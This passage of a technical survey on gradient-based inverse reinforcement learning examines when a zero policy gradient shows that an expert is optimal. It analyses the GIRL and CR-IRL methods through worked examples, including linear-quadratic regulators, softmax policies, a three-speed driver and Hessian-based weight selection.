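The simplest case is a concave return, where a zero gradient implies a global maximum because a concave function never rises above its tangent. The original two-target example worked for this reason. In problems with several steps, however, the return contains products of the probabilities of successive actions, and such products are rarely concave. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues, 2019) gives a small deterministic problem whose return is not concave in either the action probabilities or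 the softmax parameters.

A weaker property, gradient domination, is enough. The return has it if some constant $\lambda$ satisfies

$$J(\theta^*)-J(\theta)\le\lambda\,\|\nabla J(\theta)\|^2\qquad\text{for every }\theta,$$

where $\theta^*$ is the best parameter vector. A zero gradient then leaves no room for improvement, and a small one leaves little. If $\lambda=2$ and the gradient has length 0.1, the policy is within 0.02 of the best return.

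Agarwal and colleagues prove a version of this for policies whose parameters are the action probabilities themselves. They start from the performance difference lemma, which gives the exact difference in return between two policies:

$$J(\pi')-J(\pi)=\sum_s\rho_{\pi'}(s)\sum_a\pi'(a\mid s)\,A_\pi(s,a).$$

The new policy gains the old policy's advantages for the actions it takes, in the states it visits. If $\pi'$ is an optimal policy $\pi^*$, replacing each advantage by the largest one in its state, and $\rho_{\pi^*}$ by a multiple of $\rho_\pi$, gives

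$$J(\pi^*)-J(\pi)\le\max_s\frac{\rho_{\pi^*}(s)}{\rho_\pi(s)}\ \sum_s\rho_\pi(s)\max_aA_\pi(s,a).$$

The sum on the right is the fastest rate at which the return can rise as $\pi$ moves towards another policy. If no move raises the return to first order, the sum is zero. In that case $\pi$ is optimal, provided it visits every state that $\pi^*$ visits.

Suppose an agent can open a door in one room and, in the next room, press a button that gives a reward of 1. If the agent opens the door with probability $p$ and presses the button with probability $q$, its return at $\gamma=0.9$ is $0.9pq$. At $p=q=0$ both derivatives are zero, although the maximum return is 0.9. The agent never enters the second room, so the ratio in the bound is infinite. If half of all episodes began in the second room, the return would be $0.45pq+0.5q$, and the derivative with respect to $q$ at the same point would be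 0.5.

Few policy classes contain every policy. For smaller classes, Bhandari and Russo (2019), in *Global Optimality Guarantees For Policy Gradient Methods*, give a condition called closure under policy improvement. The policy improvement step of dynamic programming finds the best action in each state, assuming the old policy resumes afterwards, and makes those actions the new policy. A class is closed if improving any policy in it yields a policy that is also in it. Bhandari and Russo prove that every stationary point in a closed class is globally optimal, provided that the return is differentiable, the starting states cover every state an optimal policy visits, and the one-step problem has no suboptimal stationary points.

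It is not enough for the class to contain an optimal policy. In Bhandari and Russo's counterexample there are two states, left and right. Staying left costs 1 per step, staying right costs nothing, and moving costs 2. The policy chooses right with the same probability $\theta$ in both states. With $\gamma=0.9$ and both starting states equally likely, the expected cost works out as

$$10.5+17.5\,\theta-27\,\theta^2.$$

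Always going right costs 1 and is optimal. Always going left costs 10.5, but small increases in $\theta$ raise the cost, so a gradient method that starts there stays there. A policy improvement step from there would stay left in the left state and right in the right state, which no single $\theta$ can express. The derivative is zero only at $\theta\approx0.32$, where the cost reaches its maximum of about 13.3. GIRL would therefore accept this cost function for an expert who goes right 32% of the time, even though that policy has the highest cost in the class.

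The requirement is weaker for tasks with a fixed number of steps. If the policy has separate parameters for each step, Bhandari and Russo require only that the class contain an optimal policy, although they also need stronger conditions on the starting states. In the inverse problem, any such condition has to hold for every candidate reward, because GIRL compares them all. A class that suits the expert's true reward may not suit another candidate.

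### What GIRL's regulator tests could detect

Linear-quadratic regulators have a policy class that suits a whole family of rewards. Fazel, Ge and colleagues (2018), in *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods for the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, study linear policies $a=-Ks$ with cost $s^{\top}Qs+a^{\top}Ra$ per step. The total cost $C(K)$ is not convex in general. In three or more dimensions, two stable policies can have an unstable average whose cost is infinite. The gradient nevertheless factors into

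$$\nabla C(K)=2E_K\Sigma_K,\qquad \Sigma_K=\mathbb{E}\sum_t s_ts_t^{\top},$$

where $E_K$ is zero only if a policy improvement step leaves $K$ unchanged, which makes $K$ optimal. If $\Sigma_K$ is invertible, meaning that the visited states extend in every direction, the product can vanish only when $E_K$ does.

Fazel and colleagues also prove gradient domination, with

$$\lambda=\frac{\|\Sigma_{K^*}\|}{\sigma_{\min}(\Sigma_K)^2\,\sigma_{\min}(R)},$$

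where $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest singular value. Their proof requires a finite cost and positive definite $Q$ and $R$, so that every nonzero state and action costs something. The constant grows when actions are cheap or when the policy hardly visits some direction of the state space. The same gradient length can therefore mean a small loss under one candidate reward and a large loss under another.

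Pirotta and Restelli tested GIRL mostly on linear-quadratic regulators. Their reward was $-\sum_i\omega_i(s^{\top}Q_is+a^{\top}R_ia)$, with the weights $\omega_i$ on the simplex. If every $Q_i$ and $R_i$ is positive definite, as in the standard form of the problem, then every candidate reward is the negative of an ordinary regulator cost. Pirotta and Restelli discounted future rewards and Fazel and colleagues did not, but Bhandari and Russo prove that the discounted problem has no suboptimal stationary points either.

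The multi-dimensional tests could meet the condition on the visited states even though every episode started from the same state, and a single vector spans only a line. The expert's actions contained Gaussian noise, which spreads the states in every direction of the state space if the actions can influence all of them. Fazel and colleagues point out that a disturbance in the dynamics works as well as varying the starting state.

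When these conditions hold, no reward that GIRL could consider places a linear expert at a minimum or a saddle. The tests could therefore measure how accurately GIRL recovers the weights, but they could not have revealed its failures at minima and saddles. If one feature had rewarded distance from the target instead of penalising it, some mixtures would not have been positive definite and the guarantee would not have held.

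In one dimension the result is easy to check. Let the next state be $s+a$, let the expert's average action be $-ks$, and let the reward be $-\omega_1s^2-\omega_2a^2$. Action noise of fixed variance adds a constant to the return and multiplies the rest by a positive number, neither of which depends on $k$. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\omega_2\,k\,(1-\gamma+\gamma k)=\omega_1\,\gamma\,(1-k).$$

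Between $k=0$ and $k=1$ the left side rises from zero and the right side falls to zero, so they meet once. Elsewhere in the range where the cost is finite, the two sides have opposite signs. Each pair of positive weights therefore has exactly one stationary point, which is the optimum because the cost goes to infinity at both ends of the range. For $\gamma=0.9$ and an expert with $k=0.5$, the weights are about $(0.38,\,0.62)$.

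In their one-dimensional test, Pirotta and Restelli also fitted cubic policies and sums of Gaussian bumps. Neither class is closed under policy improvement, so the theorem does not apply to them. If a fitted cubic is exactly linear, a zero derivative with respect to its linear coefficient still shows that it is optimal. Sums of Gaussian bumps cannot reproduce a linear policy exactly, so this argument does not apply to them.

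### A softmax with a parameter for every action

One might expect the largest policy class to be the safest, since it leaves no better policy outside. For an expert who randomises, it makes the gradient condition useless. Give the policy one parameter $\theta_{s,a}$ for each state and action, and let $\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$ be proportional to $e^{\theta_{s,a}}$. Raising $\theta_{s,a}$ changes the logarithm of the probability of $a$ in state $s$ at rate $1-\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$, and that of every other action there at rate $-\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$. Substituting these rates into the policy gradient theorem, and using the fact that advantages average to zero in each state, gives

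$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial\theta_{s,a}}=\rho_\theta(s)\,\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,A_\theta(s,a).$$

A softmax policy gives every action a positive probability. If the expert also visits every state, the first two factors are positive, so the gradient is zero only if every advantage is zero. By the performance difference lemma, every policy then has the same return. The only rewards that make the gradient zero are therefore trivial ones, under which the expert's choices don't affect the return. Because the return is constant in $\theta$, the Hessian is also zero.

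Suppose an expert with a single decision chooses the first of two actions 90% of the time, and each action has a feature that equals 1 when she takes that action and 0 otherwise. The derivatives of the features' expected values with respect to the difference between the two policy parameters are $0.9\times0.1=0.09$ and $-0.09$. GIRL therefore gives the features equal weight, which implies that she is indifferent between the actions. The result would be the same if she chose the first action 60% or 99% of the time.

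The difficulty comes from the expert's randomness, however her policy is parameterized. Any informative reward gives some action a positive advantage, so a policy that always takes that action earns more than hers. Her feasible reward set therefore contains no informative reward, and she can be optimal for one only within a restricted class that excludes the better policy.

The two-target example already relied on such a restriction. Under the weights $(0.75,\,0.25)$, the expert's return was $-0.75-\sigma^2$, and taking the action 0.5 without noise would have raised it by $\sigma^2$. The expert was optimal only because every policy in the class had the same noise. The reward that GIRL recovers therefore depends on which behaviour the analyst treats as unavoidable, and it does not explain the noise if the expert chose it.

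With fewer parameters, only certain weighted sums of the advantages have to be zero, not each advantage individually. Suppose the expert chooses the first action 90% of the time in two equally common states, and a single parameter controls both. A reward that makes this action better by 1 in one state and worse by 1 in the other then gives a zero gradient. This reward is a reasonable explanation of her behavior only if she can't tell the states apart. How many rewards give a zero gradient depends on the number of independent sums, which is the policy's rank.

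### Experts who are almost certain

A nearly deterministic expert has the opposite problem, because her gradient is small under every reward. In the earlier example with two actions, one chosen with probability 0.99, the gradient was 0.0099 times the reward gap, whether the gap was positive or negative. Agarwal and colleagues note that the same effect hinders reinforcement learning in practice, because the gradient also becomes tiny near deterministic policies that are far from optimal. They penalize small probabilities to keep their algorithm away from such policies.

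The factor varies from state to state, so it shrinks the gradients of some rewards more than others. If it were 0.0099 everywhere, it would shrink them all equally and would not affect which reward GIRL selects. Suppose two equally common states have separate parameters, and the expert chooses action 1 with probability 0.99 in the first and 0.6 in the second. The factors are then 0.0099 and 0.24. A reward that makes action 1 worse by 10 in the first state, and makes no difference in the second, gives a gradient of length 0.099 per visit. A reward that makes action 1 better by 1 in the second state, and makes no difference in the first, gives 0.24. Of the two, GIRL selects the first reward because its gradient is smaller, even though that reward makes the expert's most consistent choice a serious mistake.

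The natural gradient, which some of GIRL's experiments used, corrects for this scaling. It divides by the average squared score, which is $p(1-p)$ for two actions, leaving the reward gap itself. The sign problem remains, because gaps of $-1$ and 1 have the same length. Adjusting the softmax temperature, as Pirotta and Restelli suggest for deterministic experts, does not solve it either. Doubling the temperature halves the difference between the parameters, which lowers a probability of 0.99 to about 0.91 and makes the factor $p(1-p)$ about eight times larger, but adds no evidence about what the expert wants.

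### Treating randomness as part of the objective

The gradient becomes informative again if the expert has a reason to randomise. Suppose she receives a bonus of $\alpha$ times the entropy of her action probabilities at each step, so that she maximises

$$J_\alpha(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\big(R(s_t,a_t)-\alpha\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\big)\Big].$$

For a single choice between two actions with probabilities $p$ and $1-p$, the derivative of this objective with respect to $p$ is

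$$r_1-r_2-\alpha\log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

An expert who chooses 90 to 10 therefore reveals a reward gap of $\alpha\log9\approx2.2\alpha$, where the plain condition gives zero, and one who chooses 99 to 1 reveals a gap of $4.6\alpha$. The condition now also determines the gap's sign, because a reward with the opposite gap no longer has zero gradient. The gap is still harder to estimate for more decisive experts. With 1,000 observed choices, its standard error is about $0.1\alpha$ at 90 to 10 and $0.3\alpha$ at 99 to 1.

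Economists assume that each action's payoff includes a random shock that the expert sees and the observer does not, so the bonus need not mean that people enjoy randomness. Sanghvi, Usami and colleagues (2021) show in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Explicit Policy Estimates* that, for linear rewards and a standard distribution of shocks, fitting this model is equivalent to maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning. In this model, the expert who chooses the first action 90% of the time and the second 10% of the time always picks the best action, and the shocks make the second action best one time in ten.

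Both methods solve a forward problem with the bonus at every step of the search. The conditional choice probability method, from economics, avoids this repeated optimisation in much the same way as GIRL does. It first estimates the expert's policy, then evaluates each candidate reward under that policy.

With many states and a parameter for every state and action, the gradient of $J_\alpha$ vanishes only if

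$$R(s,a)=\alpha\log\pi(a\mid s)+v(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')$$

for some function $v$ of the state, again assuming that the expert visits every state. Cao and colleagues prove the converse. For any choice of $v$, this reward makes the observed policy optimal and $v$ its value function, bonus included. No reward that passes the first-order condition can therefore place the expert at a minimum, a saddle or an inferior local maximum. In this class, the bonus removes those failures as well as the degeneracy.

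### The part of the reward that remains free

A single environment leaves the function $v$, one number per state, undetermined. Each choice reflects immediate and future reward together, and $v$ determines how to separate them. Setting $v$ to zero gives the reward $\alpha\log\pi(a\mid s)$, which merely restates the policy. Cao and colleagues observe that many maximum-entropy methods implicitly make a choice of this kind, which amounts to assuming that the expert doesn't look ahead. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* gives finite-sample guarantees for its choice, the least-squares reward, but more data from the same environment cannot establish that this is the expert's reward.

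A second expert with a different discount factor can separate the two parts. Suppose *left* and *right* lead to different rooms, each with one final reward. With $\alpha=1$ and $\gamma=0.9$, an expert chooses *left* 90% of the time. The gap of 2.2 could be an immediate reward for going left, or it could come from a final reward 2.44 higher in the left room, since $0.9\times2.44\approx2.2$. An expert with the same reward and a discount factor of 0.5 would choose *left* 90% of the time in the first case and 77% in the second.

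In Cao and colleagues' result that two sufficiently different environments determine the reward up to a constant, "sufficiently different" means that the equations

$$w(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)w(s')=\tilde w(s)-\tilde\gamma\sum_{s'}\tilde P(s'\mid s,a)\tilde w(s')$$

hold for all states and actions only if $w$ or $\tilde w$ is constant, where the tildes mark the second environment. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) interprets the condition in terms of shaping. Identification fails when some non-trivial shaping of the reward in one environment coincides with a shaping in the other, because both experts would then behave identically under the original and the shaped reward.

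With 100 states and 4 actions there are 400 equations in 200 unknowns, so the condition usually holds if actions have varied effects. But if the expert's actions never influence the next state, the equations are the same for every action, and changing the discount factor does not help. Even when the condition holds, it can be of little practical use. In the example, with discount factors of 0.9 and 0.89, the two explanations predict 90% and 89.8%, and detecting that difference would take a very large number of observations.

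One expert can be enough if the task has a deadline, the reward is the same at every step and the analyst knows the final reward. Her last choice depends only on the immediate reward and the known final one, while her earlier choices also depend on the rewards in between. Cao and colleagues prove that her choices determine the reward up to a constant if she can reach every state in the same number of steps and her possible action sequences visit the states in sufficiently varied proportions. In a deterministic task where she can stay in her starting state and reach any other within $d$ steps, a deadline of $d+1$ steps suffices.

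All these results assume that $\alpha$ is known and that both experts share it. If $\alpha$ is unknown, a 90 to 10 choice still gives the sign of the gap but not its size. The results also assume that the analyst can recover the policy for every state and action, which a restricted class may prevent. For a Gaussian policy with fixed variance, the entropy bonus has no effect, because the entropy doesn't depend on the mean. In the two-target example, the feature $(a-0.5)^2$ therefore still has zero gradient at the expert's mean of 0.5, even though that is the worst possible mean under this feature.

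## Constructing every reward that makes the gradient vanish

GIRL chooses among rewards specified by an analyst, so it may not find a good one if a feature is missing. Metelli's algorithm, CR-IRL, constructs its own reward features. It needs only the expert's trajectories and a differentiable policy, which behavioural cloning can supply. It finds the Q-functions that would make the expert's policy gradient zero, converts them into rewards, and then uses the Hessian to choose one of those rewards. Metelli, Pirotta and Restelli (2020) present the same approach in a journal article, *On the use of the policy gradient and Hessian in inverse reinforcement learning*.

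### Q-functions orthogonal to the score

By the policy gradient theorem, each component of the gradient is a sum over state-action pairs of the pair's occupancy times its score times its Q-value. Metelli treats this sum as an inner product between the score and the Q-function, where the inner product of two functions $f$ and $g$ is

$$\langle f,g\rangle=\sum_{s,a}\rho_\theta(s)\,\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,f(s,a)\,g(s,a).$$

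Two functions are orthogonal if their inner product is zero. The expert's gradient therefore vanishes exactly when her Q-function is orthogonal to all $d$ components of the score.

Any Q-function splits into a weighted sum of score components and a remainder orthogonal to them, and only the weighted sum affects the gradient. Ordinary policy gradient methods therefore learn only the weighted sum, while CR-IRL uses the remainder. A reviewer of Metelli's paper described it as an extension of the same theorem to the construction of reward features.

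With finitely many states and actions, the condition becomes a matrix equation. Multiplying the score by the action's probability gives the derivative of that probability, so let $B$ be the matrix with one row for each policy parameter, one column for each state-action pair, and entries

$$B_{j,(s,a)}=\rho_\theta(s)\,\frac{\partial\pi_\theta(a\mid s)}{\partial\theta_j}.$$

If the vector $Q$ lists the Q-values of all state-action pairs, the gradient is $BQ$, and the compatible Q-functions form the null space of $B$. The derivatives in $B$ come from the fitted policy. CR-IRL estimates the occupancies from the demonstrations by summing $\gamma^t$ over the steps $t$ that the expert spends in each state and averaging the sums over trajectories. It includes columns in $B$ only for pairs that the expert visited.

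Singular value decomposition of $B$ gives a set of perpendicular directions and the factor by which $B$ stretches each one. The directions with a factor of zero span the null space.

In PGIRL, noise could mean that no nonzero weights cancel the gradient. This rarely happens in CR-IRL, because $B$ usually has far more columns than rows, which gives it a large null space whatever the policy. Metelli concludes that CR-IRL does not need to treat optimal and suboptimal experts separately. But the analyst also loses the warning that GIRL's nonzero gradient provided about the expert at 1.5 in the two-target example. CR-IRL would construct rewards with zero gradient for that expert even if she had been aiming at 1 and missed.

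### A driver with three speeds

Suppose a driver makes a single choice between slow, medium and fast, coded as $x=0$, $1$ and $2$, and chooses each speed with probability proportional to $e^{\theta x}$. At $\theta=\ln 2$ the probabilities are $\tfrac17$, $\tfrac27$ and $\tfrac47$. The average of $x$ is $\tfrac{10}{7}$, and the score of each speed is $x-\tfrac{10}{7}$. Multiplying the scores by the probabilities gives

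$$B=\tfrac1{49}\,(-10\ \ {-6}\ \ \ 16),$$

so a Q-function is compatible with the driver's policy if

$$-5Q_{\text{slow}}-3Q_{\text{medium}}+8Q_{\text{fast}}=0.$$

This is one equation in three unknowns, and its solutions form a plane spanned by $(1,1,1)$ and $(0,8,3)$. The vector $(1,1,1)$ rewards all speeds equally, so any preference between speeds must come from $(0,8,3)$.

The equation also makes $Q_{\text{fast}}$ a weighted average of the other two values, with weights $\tfrac58$ and $\tfrac38$. Fast is the driver's most frequent choice, yet no compatible reward can make it strictly the best. Raising $\theta$ moves probability from both other speeds to fast, so if fast were strictly the best, the driver could do better with a higher $\theta$.

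### Policy rank

The number of independent rows of $B$ determines how many Q-functions remain. Metelli defines the policy rank as the dimension of the space spanned by the $d$ derivatives $\partial\pi_\theta/\partial\theta_j$, each a function of the state and the action. If the expert visits every state, the policy rank equals the rank of $B$ with all its columns. Metelli describes the policy rank as a measure of how informative a policy is about the reward.

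The rank depends on the parameter values as well as the policy class. If a policy chooses an action with probability $1/(1+e^{-\theta^2})$, the derivative of that probability is zero only at $\theta=0$. The rank is therefore 0 at $\theta=0$, where every reward makes the gradient vanish, and 1 at any other value.

With $n$ states and $k$ actions, the rank is at most

$$\min\{d,\ nk-n\}.$$

It cannot exceed $d$, because $d$ functions span at most $d$ dimensions. For the other limit, note that the action probabilities in a state sum to one for every $\theta$, so their derivatives sum to zero:

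$$\sum_a\frac{\partial\pi_\theta(a\mid s)}{\partial\theta_j}=0\qquad\text{for every state }s\text{ and parameter }j.$$

Any weighted sum of the derivatives satisfies the same $n$ equations as the derivatives themselves. These equations are independent because each involves a different state, so the span of the derivatives has dimension at most $nk-n$.

The compatible Q-functions therefore form a space of dimension at least $\max\{nk-d,\ n\}$. Extending a policy class with new parameters, without changing the policy, adds rows to $B$. Each new row is either redundant or rules out some of the remaining Q-functions, so a richer class never enlarges the space.

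Even the richest policy class leaves an $n$-dimensional space of rewards that make the gradient vanish. Metelli correctly concludes that no policy class can determine a unique reward, but this space contains no useful reward. Functions of the state alone never affect the gradient and already fill $n$ dimensions, so they are all that remains when the rank reaches $nk-n$. In the driver example, adding a separate parameter for the medium speed raises the rank from 1 to 2 and leaves only multiples of $(1,1,1)$. The same degeneracy made the full softmax policy useless to GIRL.

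The rank can be well below the number of parameters. For a taxi moving on a grid, Metelli used a softmax policy with 240 parameters, 40 for each of six actions. Adding the same 40 numbers to every action's parameters leaves the policy unchanged, so the rank cannot exceed 200. He found a rank of 195, and 185 when the policy also took a random action 10% of the time. The difference is probably numerical, because mixing in random actions multiplies every derivative by 0.9, which cannot change the rank. Without random actions, a clear gap separated the zero and nonzero singular values, but with them the values declined gradually, so the rank depended on the cutoff for counting a value as zero.

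### From Q-functions to rewards

A compatible Q-function may not make the gradient vanish when used as a reward. For example, a function that equals 1 in one room and 0 elsewhere depends only on the state, so it is orthogonal to the score and therefore compatible. But if that function were the reward, the expert would have a reason to go to that room more often.

The Bellman equation converts a Q-function into the reward that produces it:

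$$R(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\sum_{a'}\pi_\theta(a'\mid s')\,Q(s',a').$$

This requires the transition probabilities, which are hard to estimate from an expert's demonstrations alone.

CR-IRL avoids the problem through reward shaping. If the potential $\chi$ is the expert's own value function $V$, shaping turns the reward into

$$R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)V(s')-V(s)=Q(s,a)-V(s),$$

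which is the advantage. The transition probabilities are absorbed into $Q$, and $V(s)$ is the average of the Q-values in $s$ under the expert's policy. CR-IRL therefore only has to subtract this average from each compatible Q-function.

The expert's policy gradient is zero when the result is used as the reward. Her average reward in every state is zero, so the value of continuing with her policy is also zero, and the Q-function equals the reward. Subtracting a function of the state does not change the inner product with the score, which is therefore still zero.

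For the driver, the average of $(0,8,3)$ is $\tfrac{16+12}{7}=4$, so the reward becomes $(-4,4,-1)$. The constant $(1,1,1)$ becomes zero. One reward is left, up to scale and sign. The driver's return under it is

$$J(\theta)=-\frac{(e^\theta-2)^2}{1+e^\theta+e^{2\theta}},$$

which is highest at her own $\theta=\ln 2$. Under the opposite reward, $(4,-4,1)$, her policy is the worst in the class, so CR-IRL needs the Hessian to choose the sign.

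Subtracting the averages removes the $n$ dimensions that depend only on the state, which leaves $n(k-1)$ minus the policy rank. With 100 states, 4 actions and an expert who has visited every state-action pair, this is 300 minus the policy rank.

| Policy rank | Dimension of the compatible Q-functions | Independent reward features |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 390 | 290 |
| 150 | 250 | 150 |
| 299 | 101 | 1 |
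| 300 | 100 | 0 |

An analyst who already has features can make them compatible by subtracting their projection onto the score. Metelli did this with automatically generated features in the taxi problem, but this can change what a feature rewards. For example, a feature that equals 1 for driving fast and 0 otherwise becomes $(4,-4,1)/13$ after subtracting its projection and its average, so driving slow now has the highest value.

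### What the shortcut loses

In his thesis, Metelli acknowledges that using advantages prevents CR-IRL from considering some rewards. Using the Bellman equation instead keeps every dimension of the null space, but the $n$ extra dimensions are only shaping terms, because the equation turns a function $f(s)$ into $f(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)f(s')$. As long as the environment stays fixed, each reward that CR-IRL misses is a shaped version of one it keeps, with the same gradient and Hessian.

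As with other shaped rewards, the loss matters once the environment changes. Suppose the three speeds lead to different destinations, which give rewards of 0, 80 and 30 one step later. With $\gamma=0.9$, the Q-values of the speeds are 0, 72 and 27, and their average under the driver's policy is 36. The constructed reward is $-36$, 36 and $-9$ when the driver chooses a speed, and zero at the destinations. If slow and medium later swap destinations, slow becomes the best choice under the original reward, but medium is still best under the constructed reward. Metelli calls the advantage more local and more transferable than the Q-function, but it still depends on where each action led before the change.

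Even when the dynamics are known, the gradient does not determine how to divide the reward between the choice and the destinations. Rewards of 0, 72 and 27 at the moment of choice would also make the gradient vanish.

Metelli mentions in his slides that using the advantage as the reward lets a learning algorithm use a smaller discount factor. Continuing with the expert's policy has zero value under this reward, so an agent that considers only the immediate reward can find actions that improve on that policy.

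Metelli also suggests constructing the rewards without going through Q-functions. With the G(PO)MDP form of the gradient, one could take each state-action pair, add up the scores of the actions up to each visit to it, with discounting, and use the total as the pair's column. The null space would then consist of rewards. This would avoid the second singular value decomposition that CR-IRL needs because its features are no longer perpendicular after the averages are subtracted. But the matrix would probably be noisier, because each entry would include the scores of earlier actions.

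### Pairs the expert never visited

The construction assigns no reward to actions missing from the demonstrations. Suppose the driver's seven recorded decisions are four medium and three fast. Their average speed code is $\tfrac{10}{7}$, so maximum likelihood again gives $\theta=\ln 2$, and the fitted policy gives slow a probability of $\tfrac{1}{7}$ although the driver never chose it. Because slow is missing from the record, $B$ has only two columns. The compatible Q-values for medium and fast are $(8,3)$, and the rewards are $(4,-1)$. Leaving out the slow column has the same effect as setting its Q-value to zero.

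If the states and actions are known, Metelli suggests giving unvisited state-action pairs a large negative reward. In the taxi problem he used the lowest reward of any visited pair. In the driver example, this rule gives the slow action a reward of $-1$, and the gradient under the completed reward is $-0.61$. A reward of $-10$ makes the gradient 1.22, and only $-4$ keeps it at zero. The penalty can therefore break the zero-gradient condition that CR-IRL is meant to satisfy, although the effect is small if the fitted policy rarely takes the missing actions.

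In continuous spaces the expert hardly ever visits exactly the same pair twice. CR-IRL treats the recorded pairs as a finite problem and then extends each feature $\phi$ to other pairs by averaging over the nearest recorded ones:

$$\phi(s,a)=\frac{\sum_iK_i\,\phi(s_i,a_i)}{\sum_iK_i},\qquad K_i=\exp\Big(-\frac{\|s-s_i\|^2}{2\sigma_S^2}-\frac{\|a-a_i\|^2}{2\sigma_A^2}\Big).$$

The bandwidths $\sigma_S$ and $\sigma_A$ control how quickly a neighbour's influence falls with distance. In a one-dimensional regulator, Metelli used two neighbours and bandwidths of 4. If the neighbours have feature values of 2 and $-1$ and lie 1 and 3 units away, their weights are 0.97 and 0.75, and the new pair gets their weighted average, about 0.69.

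Treating the recorded pairs as a finite problem has two drawbacks. Most states occur with only one action, so subtracting the policy's average requires feature values for actions the expert did not take there. The number of columns also grows with the number of recorded steps, and the second decomposition needs on the order of that number cubed in operations. Twenty trajectories of 100 steps could need 8 billion operations. Another reviewer of Metelli's paper questioned whether the method could handle large datasets.

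Interpolation also gives ordinary-looking values far from any data, because an average always lies between the values of the neighbours. Metelli therefore adds a gradual penalty. For an unvisited pair he uses

$$R_{\text{pen}}=\alpha\bar R+(1-\alpha)\bar p,\qquad\alpha=0.5,$$

where $\bar R$ is the interpolated reward, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and $\bar p$ measures closeness to the demonstrations on the same scale. A pair with $\bar R=0.8$ gets 0.9 if it is as close to the data as possible and 0.4 if it is very far away.

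In the regulator, learning without the penalty was slow and erratic. The best number of neighbours also varied, from one for a noisy expert to 50 for a nearly deterministic one. With the penalty, the number made little difference. But half of the reward for unvisited pairs is then for staying near the demonstrations and does not come from the expert's gradient.

### How many parameters the policy should have

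Metelli describes the choice of policy class as a trade-off. If the policy has many parameters, the reward has to account for the value of each one, including errors from behavioural cloning, so it may overfit. If the policy has few, the reward has fewer constraints to satisfy, which he expects to help it generalise. However, the choice of reward then depends more on the Hessian criterion.

Besides the risk of overfitting, using a larger policy class means assuming that the expert had more policies to choose from. If the driver can only shift her speeds through $\theta$, the reward $(-4,4,-1)$ makes her policy optimal. Adding a separate parameter for medium speed lets the analyst match her recorded choices more closely, but the larger class also contains policies that choose medium speed almost always. These policies do better under the same reward, so its gradient at her policy is no longer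 zero, and CR-IRL excludes it even if it is her true reward.

Metelli argues that an imperfect policy class does less harm here than in pure behavioural cloning, because the fitted policy never controls an agent. He accepts that a very inaccurate fitted policy would spoil the features, and he leaves open how its errors affect the recovered reward.

One reviewer mainly objected that a feature set rich enough to bring the gradient to zero suggests overfitting, so the reward may not work when the dynamics or the available actions change. Metelli largely concedes the point about transfer in his thesis. He did not test transfer, and he writes that a reward penalising departures from the expert's policy will tend to reproduce that policy. He expects hand-made features to transfer better because they encode which states and actions are similar, although an expert who explores almost every state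 and action might also yield a more transferable reward.

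## Ranking the remaining rewards by the Hessian

Every weighted sum of CR-IRL's reward features makes the expert's policy gradient zero, including sums under which her policy is a minimum or a saddle point. Metelli therefore uses the Hessian first to rule out the rewards under which her policy is not a maximum, and then to pick, from the rest, the one that penalises departures from her policy most heavily.

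For the driver with three speeds, checking that the Hessian has no positive eigenvalue was enough, because only the sign of the reward was undetermined. With two or more independent features, infinitely many rewards can pass this test. An optimal expert's true reward always passes, since the Hessian at a maximum has no positive eigenvalue. But the expected return under that reward may have a broad peak at her policy, so choosing the reward with the sharpest peak needs a separate justification.

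### The policy Hessian from demonstrations

The Hessian follows from differentiating the return twice. The first derivative of $J=\sum_\tau p_\theta(\tau)\,G(\tau)$ is $\sum_\tau p_\theta\,\nabla\log p_\theta\,G$. Differentiating the product $p_\theta\,\nabla\log p_\theta$ gives two terms, so

$$\nabla^2_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\big[W(\tau)\,G(\tau)\big],\qquad W(\tau)=\nabla\log p_\theta(\tau)\,\nabla\log p_\theta(\tau)^{\top}+\nabla^2\log p_\theta(\tau).$$

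The transition probabilities drop out again, because $\nabla^2\log p_\theta(\tau)$ is the sum of $\nabla^2\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$ over the steps of the trajectory. The average of $W$ is zero, since the probabilities of all trajectories sum to one whatever $\theta$ is. Subtracting a baseline $b$ from the return therefore leaves the expected value unchanged, and Metelli estimates the Hessian for reward feature $i$ by

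$$\hat H_i=\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^NW(\tau_j)\big(G_i(\tau_j)-b\big),$$

where $G_i(\tau)$ is the discounted sum of feature $i$ along the trajectory. For a single entry of the matrix, the baseline with the lowest variance is the average of the squared entry of $W$ times the return, divided by the average squared entry.

In the two-target example with $\sigma=1$, the matrix $W$ is the single number $(a-0.5)^2-1$. Under the weights $(0.75,\,0.25)$, the reward is $-(a-0.5)^2-0.75$. The average of its product with $W$ is $-2$, which matches the second derivative computed earlier.

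The return of a linear reward is the weighted sum of the feature returns, so its Hessian is the same weighted sum of feature Hessians:

$$H(\omega)=\omega_1H_1+\dots+\omega_qH_q.$$

The analyst can compute the feature Hessians once from the demonstrations and then examine any weights without further data.

### Three ways to choose the weights

Metelli's first criterion looks for the weights that make the largest eigenvalue as negative as possible:

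$$\min_\omega\ \lambda_{\max}(H(\omega))\quad\text{subject to}\quad H(\omega)+\epsilon I\preceq0,\quad\|\omega\|_2\le1.$$

Here $A\preceq0$ means that $A$ has no positive eigenvalue, and $\epsilon\ge0$ is a small safety margin. Without a limit on the length of $\omega$, scaling up the weights would make the largest eigenvalue arbitrarily negative. At a maximum, the return falls most slowly along the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue, so the criterion makes the flattest direction as steep as possible.

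This problem is convex because the largest eigenvalue of $H(\omega)$ is the maximum of the curvature $x^{\top}H(\omega)x$ over all directions $x$ of length one, and for each fixed $x$ this curvature is linear in $\omega$. The problem is also a semidefinite program, which minimises a linear function while requiring that a matrix that depends linearly on the unknowns has no positive eigenvalues. Here, the program minimises a number $t\le-\epsilon$ subject to $H(\omega)-tI\preceq0$.

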